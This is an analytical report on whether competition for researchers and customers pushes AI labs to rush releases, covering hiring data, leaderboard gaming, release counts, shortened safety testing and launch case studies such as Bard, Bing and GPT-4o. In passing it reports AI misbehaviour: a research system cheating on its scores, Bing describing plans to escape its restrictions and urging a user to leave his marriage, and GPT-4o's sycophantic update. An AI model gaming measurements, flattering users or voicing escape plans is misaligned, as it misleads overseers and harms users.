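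Of the people who left DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and engineering hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later.

Counts of these moves depend heavily on the method. Another data source, People in AI, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in a year and 785 leaving, according to Ning, whereas Zeki found three arrivals per departure. The two sources may have covered different months and job titles. Fast hiring, rather than high turnover, could explain the median tenure of 0.8 years that People in AI gives for researchers at Anthropic. The same source found that Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150% over the year, so at least 60% of the staff had been there for less than a year, even if nobody had left.

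In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire put two-year staff retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. The figures are old for such a fast-moving market, but they show that Anthropic was already attracting its rivals' staff before the departures of 2026, and that DeepMind was then retaining staff almost as well as Anthropic.

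Chinese labs also recruit from each other. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's large internet companies over the past year, ChinaTechNews reports. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Few of the best researchers need to go abroad for such work. China employed 27.1% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 and 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. These figures come from Carnegie China research summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

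### Google's losses in June 2026

Noam Shazeer, who was helping to lead Google's work on Gemini, announced a move to OpenAI on June 17, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Some reports say June 18, probably because of time zones. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. On June 19, John Jumper announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

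US stock markets were closed that Friday for Juneteenth. On Monday, June 22, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed about 5% lower at $349.56. The company lost $225 billion in market value, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures reported by Parameter, a financial news site.

Other reports gave losses of $245 billion, $256 billion or $270 billion. Some used larger falls from earlier in the day, when the shares were down by as much as 7%. Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* dated the loss to June 19, when nobody could trade the shares. The $225 billion figure is the best to use because it matches the closing price.

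Several other things could have pushed Alphabet's shares down that day. CNBC's *Alphabet paces for worst day in a year after AI talent exits* mentions an interview published on Sunday in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI models as commoditised, or easy to swap for one another. Investors were already uneasy about Alphabet's heavy spending on AI, for which it had raised $141 billion since October. Gmail and YouTube users reported outages. SpaceX shares fell 10%, and Alphabet owned almost 5% of the company, according to Rallies, an investment site.

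Alphabet did worse than other large technology companies, so a general market fall doesn't fully explain the drop, but no one can say how much of the $225 billion was due to the two researchers. Morningstar's *Alphabet*, a note to investors, left its estimate of the company's value unchanged because Google still had its chips, data centres and products.

Neither researcher has publicly explained the move. Kahn thinks money is an unlikely motive because both were already rich, and suspects that Jumper saw better scientific opportunities at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) suggests that researchers may be drawn by shares in companies about to go public, and frustrated by queues for chips inside Google, which was selling computing power to outside customers, including Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on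 AlphaFold with Jumper, soon followed to Anthropic. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other prominent researchers to found a start-up.

Whatever the cause, managers at other labs saw a rival's shares fall sharply after two departures. Even if the market overreacted, those managers have a reason to give their best researchers what they want. The effect on safety depends on whether those researchers want faster releases, more time, or something unrelated.

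### Pay that rewards visible results

Companies often defend large bonuses as necessary to keep talented people. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) model mathematically what happens when every employer reasons this way. Workers in the model differ in ability and have several tasks, only some of which employers can measure and reward.

An example with invented numbers shows how competition raises bonuses. An able researcher produces ten measurable improvements a year and an ordinary one four, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring.

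| | Salary | Bonus per improvement | Able researcher earns | Ordinary researcher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | $400,000 | $20,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Lab B | $300,000 | $40,000 | $700,000 | $460,000 |

The able researcher moves to Lab B and the ordinary one stays at Lab A. Lab B has attracted the person it wanted without identifying them, but it has also doubled the reward for easily measured work. Its staff now lose more money whenever they stop to check for a rare fault or help a colleague. Lab A must raise its own bonus to compete. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that this escalation shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation.

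They find that welfare first rises with competition and then falls. A single dominant employer weakens incentives, particularly for less able workers, in order to keep more of the profits, and some competition corrects this. When competition has gone too far, a cap on bonuses can help, but it can also create other distortions.

The model would explain haste at AI labs if the labs paid researchers for benchmark scores or launch dates, but the reported pay packages don't show that they do. The packages consist largely of shares, whose value depends on the whole company and would probably fall after a serious accident. OpenAI gave some employees bonuses worth millions of dollars in August 2025, just before it launched GPT-5. The timing suggests a link with the launch, but the company was also trying to stop Meta from hiring its staff.

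Outside offers, like bonuses, may encourage researchers to favour work that is easy to show. 36Kr found that companies in China set the pay of ordinary AI researchers according to their best-known papers and their experience on important projects. A researcher who wants a better offer next year therefore has reason to do work that outsiders can see. A colleague who spends the year finding reasons to delay a model may have done more for safety, but will find that harder to prove to another employer. This is the most plausible way that Bénabou and Tirole's argument applies to AI labs, though nobody appears to have tested it there.

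Frequent job changes could make the problem worse, because an employee who leaves within two years may be gone when a fault appears. Departures also interrupt projects and break up teams that have learned to work together, as Axios notes, so competition for staff could delay a release as easily as speed it up.

### Products, publication and the pressure to ship

DeepMind has moved researchers from open-ended science to products. It reassigned most of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors within about a year, some of them to Gemini, and 13 of the 29 have now left the company. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. Such moves leave a company less time for work without an immediate use, which could include research on how models fail.

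Competition for customers explains this change better than competition for staff does. Google wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the change drove some researchers away. If Google had been thinking only of recruitment, it would have had good reason to protect the long-term science that attracted those researchers. DeepMind hasn't abandoned such work, though. Zeki found that it was gaining people in robotics and machine learning for science.

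Commercial competition also led DeepMind to limit what it publishes. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from its research. Staff found it harder to publish work that might reveal a valuable technique or a weakness in a Google product. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

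An embargo on publishing research can make a product less safe even if it doesn't shorten testing, because outside experts have less chance to notice a fault or learn from one. It also makes hiring more valuable to rivals, who can no longer read the results and must recruit someone who knows them. Zeki's researchers think the limits weakened DeepMind's appeal to academics. The timing fits, but other labs were offering large sums of money over the same period.

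There is some evidence that slow releases drive researchers away. Shazeer first left Google in 2021, frustrated that it was slow to turn LaMDA, an early chatbot system, into a product. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, and current and former employees told Kahn that the lab was still bureaucratic and averse to risk. In June 2026, Google's main Gemini models often ranked outside the top five. Kahn doubts that a company content to match its rivals can attract and keep the best researchers.

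If Google's managers agree, they have a reason to release models faster even when customers would wait. But some DeepMind staff complain that it is too slow to build products, while others dislike having to build them at all. A faster schedule might keep researchers like Shazeer and lose those who came for long-term science. There is no public evidence that a lab has brought forward a launch to please its staff or attract new ones. Meta responded to Llama 4's poor reception by offering researchers more money.

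A lab's own records could settle whether the need to attract staff adds to the pressure to release products. They might show managers discussing recruitment when they set a launch date, or more good candidates accepting offers after a successful release. Without such records, this pressure is a reasonable suspicion.

### Whether researchers reward caution

Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which implies that competition for staff can also push labs to act responsibly. SignalFire's figures are consistent with this, as Anthropic had the highest retention of the four labs and gained staff from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of those who moved gave safety as a reason, including Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" first. Axios reports that top researchers also consider whether they trust a company's leaders to use power responsibly.

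However, Anthropic had other attractions. By mid-2025 it had some of the best coding models and a reputation for giving researchers freedom, and by 2026 it could offer shares before its stock market listing. Axios reported that Amodei has worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. DeepMind's 78% retention in 2025 also weakens the theory, because it almost equalled Anthropic's even though DeepMind didn't have the same reputation for putting safety first.

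Pay would provide a better test of whether researchers value caution. If they do, a careful lab should be able to hire them for less than a careless one would have to offer. An investigator could compare competing offers to the same person and see how often people accept the lower one. Anthropic's stock market listing provides another test, because new recruits can no longer get shares before they trade publicly. If the company still attracts people as easily, its mission or its research probably matters more than that financial advantage did.

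Even if researchers do prefer cautious labs, the industry may not become safer. When a careful researcher leaves a careless lab for a careful one, the total number of careful researchers stays the same, but the careless lab has one fewer to object to its plans. The move helps only if the old lab improves to prevent further departures, or if the new one makes better use of the researcher's work. Amodei reports that rivals became more interested in Anthropic's practices after losing candidates, but the hiring data don't show whether any of them changed how they test models.

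### If AI does the research

Labs are paying record sums for researchers while trying to automate research. These are probably compatible for now, because a person who can choose good experiments becomes more valuable when AI can run a hundred of them instead of ten. Kahn describes a test by the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, whose system proposed ways to improve AI training and computing, ran the experiments and kept what worked. The system achieved the best results yet on three benchmarks, but it also found ways to cheat on the measurements, and the staff had to change how they scored it.

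In that test, AI ran the experiments and people decided whether the results meant anything. If AI also learns to choose worthwhile questions and detect false successes, the same researchers could lose most of their bargaining power. Ning argues that the extra pay goes to whatever is scarcest at the moment. The next shortage could be of chips, electricity or people who can turn models into useful products. ChinaTechNews already reports that fewer Chinese teams are training their own large models and that demand is growing for people who can apply AI in particular industries.

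Some researchers expect this and want to earn what they can before it happens, according to Axios. Their employers also have reason to pay more now if they believe that the people they hire in the next year or two will build the systems that do the rest of the work. This belief could increase the pressure to hurry, because both sides would think they had little time to get ahead.

Automation would also weaken any influence researchers have in favour of caution. A lab has to listen to researchers it can't replace, but their threats to resign matter less once AI can do most of their work. If hiring rewards careful labs, the effect may be strongest now and fade as the models become more capable.

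## Rankings, release dates and testing time

A lab that pays tens of millions of dollars for a researcher wants a better model in return, and most outsiders use public rankings to judge whether it got one. Rankings, release dates and testing times are the closest thing to hard data on whether competition makes AI firms rush, though none measures haste directly.

### How the contest is scored

Fixed benchmarks no longer distinguish between models once they all score highly, and a model can also score highly because its developer trained it on the questions. In Axios' July 2026 report *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, describes "a crisis in benchmarking" and says that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

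Arena, the leaderboard based on votes, began at Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. It has no fixed questions, because visitors type their own requests, and they vote without knowing which models are answering. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

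1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The method works even if some models never meet, but it assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says the ranking influences funding and publicity. Arena sells labs and businesses detailed analysis of how models perform, and by June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

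The labs clearly care about the votes, but it is harder to show that a high rank wins customers. A firm usually climbs the ranking by releasing a better model, which would raise its sales anyway.

### Keeping the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 unreleased models competing in Arena under private names in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March. A company could enter many versions, look at their scores and release only the best.

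Suppose a lab enters 27 identical copies of one model. Each score will be slightly wrong because it depends on who happened to vote. If the errors are typically about 10 points, the top copy's score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of them and also competes on Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

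LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. That is true, but a lab that keeps only the higher score still gains from chance.

The size of the gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty versions in another. LMArena points out that this gain depends on how much the versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

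LMArena's figure seems safer, and it is still large enough to change the rankings. In March 2026 only nine points separated the top three firms, so an extra 11 would have moved the third into first place. The advantage would fade, but perhaps not until after the launch publicity.

LMArena also said it published scores only for models that companies release. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, thought this missed the paper's point, because a lab can release whichever version did best. LMArena then promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten versions at once.

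Labs can also train on the questions Arena's visitors ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

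### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on Saturday, April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) explains that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta had disclosed this in small print. The version Meta did release ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when Arena tested it.

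LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and it tightened its own rules. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

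Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because the model fell short of the company's own expectations, according to a report cited by The Verge. Competition seems to have pushed Meta to seek a flattering LMArena score more clearly than it pushed the company to release early. The score did Meta little good. LMArena rebuked the company within two days, and the model's poor reception helped to start Zuckerberg's expensive hiring campaign.

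### Trust in rankings in late 2026

Rankings have lost some credibility since then, but not much influence. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that labs found in 2026 that their models could score well by exploiting a benchmark's rules without having the matching ability, and that business buyers increasingly wanted to know which model suited their own work. Arena, a model evaluation platform, argues that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January.

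Arena has also started to rank models on alignment. It checks whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The ranking gives labs a reason to compete on good behaviour, but a lab could tune a model for it, as Meta tuned one for conversation.

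### Counting releases

The table below compares the pace of releases in different years. A release is a day on which a company first offered the general public a language model with a version number new to its product line, so two models on one day count once. The count leaves out the smallest models (such as Haiku and Flash-Lite), image models, models with published weights, special modes, and revisions that kept their old number, such as GPT-4 Turbo.

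| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, to December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| All three | 5 | 17 | 27 |
| Average days per release | 73 | 21 | 13 |

These counts are minimums, because public lists may miss some releases. A different counting rule would also change them. Two of Google's releases in November 2026 were adaptations of Gemini 4 Carbon, which had come out days earlier, and without them the total for 2026 would be 25. But no sensible rule would remove the increase, which happened despite OpenAI's pauses in training that year.

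Much of the increase consists of smaller updates. In 2026 each company began only one new whole-number generation (Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4). Google built Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash each on the version before it, starting from 3.5 Flash, all between May and September. Version numbers are partly a marketing choice, so they are only a rough guide to how much a model has changed.

More frequent releases also don't prove shorter testing, since a lab can test several models at once. OpenAI released a model about every six weeks in 2026. If it had tested each one for six months, as it reportedly did with GPT-4, about four models would have been in testing at any time. That is possible, but it would require four times the staff and chips, or much faster tests.

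### Launches within a day of each other

The companies often release models at nearly the same time. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. From September 1 to 3, all three companies released models on successive days: Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Altogether, seven pairs of rival releases in 2026 fell on the same day or consecutive days.

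Some of this clustering is coincidence. All three companies prefer to release models on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and they released more in the autumn. Random dates that followed those habits would produce about three such pairs on average, and seven or more about one time in twenty. The only such pair in 2025 was OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out a day later, and one pair is about what would be expected by chance that year. The clustering in 2026 therefore looks real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

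Launches close together could result from federal reviews that finished at the same time, rather than from the companies reacting to each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have to deal with a voluntary federal review.

Even a deliberate reply to a rival need not involve less testing, because no lab builds a model in a day. On Arena, a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model passed it on November 20, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues infer that Google must have been testing several versions at once. A lab that keeps a finished model in reserve and releases it to upstage a rival loses no testing time. The danger is greater when the rival launches while the lab is still running its tests.

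Each day of delay seems to matter more when leads are short. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for only 22 days when OpenAI's o3 overtook it in Epoch AI's index in April 2025. A lab that spent an extra month testing a model with a similar lead might launch it in second place.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with o3. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also complained that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI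 cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". Neither reply included the number of days spent on testing.

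Eight sources inside and outside the company make it likely that these testers had much less time. But the comparison may exaggerate the change, because it sets the longest testing time for GPT-4 against the shortest for o3. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, while some of those testing o3 had less than a week.

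Fifteen months later, some testers told Axios that they had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The two reports may involve different people or companies, so they don't establish a trend. Not every testing period can have shrunk to days by April 2025, because testers were still describing a fall from weeks to days in 2026. Testing periods presumably varied a great deal between those dates.

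Axios also found that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and extra days would only partly solve these problems. Suppose a full evaluation needs 6,000 runs and the lab allows 1,000 a day, shared equally among five groups. Each group gets 200 runs a day and needs 30 days to finish, instead of six with the whole allowance. Raising the cap would help as much as extending the window, and might cost the lab less.

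Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

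Outside testers have little leverage to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains in public may not get access to the next model, so the public record could understate the problem.

### Late and missing reports

Firms sometimes publish a model's system card only after the public has started using the model. Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, labelled experimental but open to anyone, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, as Obsolete noted, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one in July.

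A late report is poor evidence of late testing, because a company may finish its tests on time and write them up slowly. A prompt report may also describe tests that lasted only two days. Late reports still do harm, because outside experts can't point out gaps in the tests until after the launch. A report that gave the start and end dates of testing would be more useful than one that merely came out on time.

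### When a short window does no harm

Testing windows can shrink because of automation as well as haste, since automated tests can run thousands of cases overnight. The shorter window is harmless if these tests catch what slower methods would have caught. According to Windows Central, testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, so a one-week test would have to work about nine times as fast to get equally far. A lab could check whether its automated tests are thorough enough by running them on an old model and counting how many of the model's known faults they find.

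A small update to a model that the lab has already tested may also need less time. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for GPT-4.5 that it had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. But it did so after what it called extensive safety evaluations, and a lab can't know in advance that an update is minor. Small changes also add up: if each of seven updates makes a model 10% better at something dangerous, the last version is almost twice as good at it as the original. Lighter testing is therefore safest when the lab compares each version with the last one it tested fully, not just with the one before. The small-update explanation doesn't fit o3 anyway, since o3 was strong enough to take first place in Epoch AI's index.

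Some companies now release a model to selected users first. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and released each to the public 13 days later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations in April 2026, but waited until June to release Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Early access can replace some testing before release if the early users take the same risks the public would, and if the company has time to act on what they find. Thirteen days may be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a large model.

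Testing can also begin before training ends. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside groups received early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards to show the underlying abilities. A week of testing the finished model may therefore follow much longer testing of earlier versions. Later training can change the model's behaviour, so testers need to repeat their most important tests on the final version. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that testing during training matters more than testing the finished model, because a capable misaligned model could do harm before its release.

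Several of these explanations could be true of one launch, and each would leave different traces in a lab's records:

| Reason for a shorter window | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Haste | Windows shrink when a rival is about to launch, even for major new models |
| Automated tests | Windows shrink for all models, but the number and variety of tests hold steady or grow |
| Smaller updates | Windows shrink for revisions but stay long for new generations |
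| Staged access | Testing before the first limited release shrinks, but the time until public release does not |
| Testing during training | Time with the finished model shrinks, but testers start earlier |

An investigator would need to know when training ended and when each tester got access, to which version and with what limits. The most revealing detail would be when managers set the launch date. If they set it before testing began and would not have moved it for a bad result, more testing time would have made little difference. Staff alleged that managers treated the launch date this way for GPT-4o, which was given a single week of testing in 2024.

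## Launches said to have been rushed

Reporters, companies and plaintiffs' lawyers have reconstructed several AI launches in enough detail to examine whether competition rushed them. The useful questions about each launch are whether a rival affected the date, what the company shortened or skipped, what went wrong, and whether more time would have caught the fault. Of the five best-known cases, Google's Bard has the strongest evidence of a rival's influence and GPT-4o has the strongest evidence of harm, though much of that harm followed later updates that nobody has linked to a rival's launch.

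### Bard and Bing, early 2023

Google announced a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but decided it was too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Communications Today. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives who review new technology that the chief executive was pushing hard to release AI and that they should fast-track it.

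Google's launch is unusually good evidence of a rival's influence, because the company had held back similar technology for over two years and hurried only after a competitor succeeded with it. The technology had improved since Meena, so the comparison isn't perfect, but Google's managers gave ChatGPT as their reason for hurrying at the time.

Google also lowered its standards. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal, drew on interviews with 18 current and former workers. Google scores products on their readiness for release. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that a score of 80 or 85% on "fairness" (the absence of bias) might be enough for a launch, though child safety still had to reach 100%.

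When Google asked employees to try Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on how to land a plane would often have led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February asking Google not to launch it. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

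Bard made its most famous error before it was open to the public. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, Microsoft presented its new Bing search engine the next day, and Google held its own event the day after that. Shortly before Google's event, Reuters noticed a mistake in a Bard advertisement, according to its report in TechCentral. Bard's answer said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken them in 2004.

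Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, partly because of the error and partly because Google's event had disappointed investors, who already feared that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Someone at Google could have caught the mistake in a few minutes with the company's own search engine, without more months of testing.

Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. The two newspaper investigations, published within about a month, didn't report that anyone had been harmed by following Bard's advice. They are good evidence that Google overrode its reviewers because of a rival, but they don't establish whether the reviewers were right.

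ChatGPT had less influence on Microsoft's schedule. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft also started breaking up one of its largest ethics teams that autumn, before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about faults the company could fix later, Communications Today reported. Schillace sent the email after Bing had launched, so although people often quote it to explain Bing's faults, it is better evidence of the company's attitude than of how it chose the launch date.

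OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The chatbot argued with early users, described plans to escape its restrictions, and urged Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his marriage. Roose wrote that the conversation had disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep, GeekWire reported.

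Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of the product's first week, attributed the chatbot's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft argued that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab", partly because it hadn't foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment.

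The point about unexpected uses is fair, but it is a weak excuse for this fault. A tester can ask fifteen questions in an afternoon, and OpenAI had already warned that the model wasn't ready. A few more weeks would probably have revealed the problem. It was also easy to contain, as Microsoft soon did by limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said most people found their answers within five exchanges. The product was still in a limited preview, though it reached people in more than 169 countries.

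### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, but this would have meaningfully reduced the time for testing only if OpenAI would otherwise have launched weeks or months later.

The *Washington Post* investigated the launch that July, in a report reprinted by the *Sun Journal*. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The report doesn't say the leaders chose that date because of Google.

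GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's preparedness process, which checks models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Testers compressed the work into one week, despite complaints from staff. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

A member of the preparedness team, speaking for OpenAI, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and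 had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work.

The fallback plan makes the party invitation less damning, because a bad result could have changed which model OpenAI launched, though not the date. But the company also warned the advisers who review the test results that they would have little time to do so, which made the tests less useful. The team member said the staff told each other afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

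Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe of the kind they tested for has followed. The episode is therefore good evidence that the testing was rushed, but not that the model was dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites the episode as a sign that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks. Trout argues that competition encourages firms to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because customers notice them, but doesn't reward firms in the same way for preventing rare disasters. The GPT-4o launch is consistent with this argument, though a single week of rushed testing isn't enough to establish it.

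The model was later associated with a different kind of serious harm. Some users became delusional or suicidal during long conversations with it, a problem that another month of testing for biological weapons risks wouldn't have revealed.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

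OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers using several signals, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated answers. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

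Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their concern. The company went ahead because the users in the trial liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

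OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers had a reason to delay the launch but gave more weight to the numbers.

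Neither account shows that a rival affected the launch date, and OpenAI's doesn't mention competitors. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to return to this version every day, and that this counted in its favour because OpenAI had come to treat repeat visits as an important measure of success. A company with no close rival might also want more visits, so this launch is weak evidence that competition causes haste.

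Extending the A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured whether people liked the model, and many people like flattery. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. A delay might have prevented the launch if it had lasted until that test was ready, but otherwise it might have changed nothing.

OpenAI only partly corrected the problem by withdrawing the release. It began the withdrawal four days after the release started, which seems to support the view that companies can easily correct a hosted chatbot, but the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Users therefore kept a milder form of the problem until August, when OpenAI made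 the less flattering GPT-5 its default model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm may have been while OpenAI was still working on a correction, although they don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, and not all of them were due to the April update.

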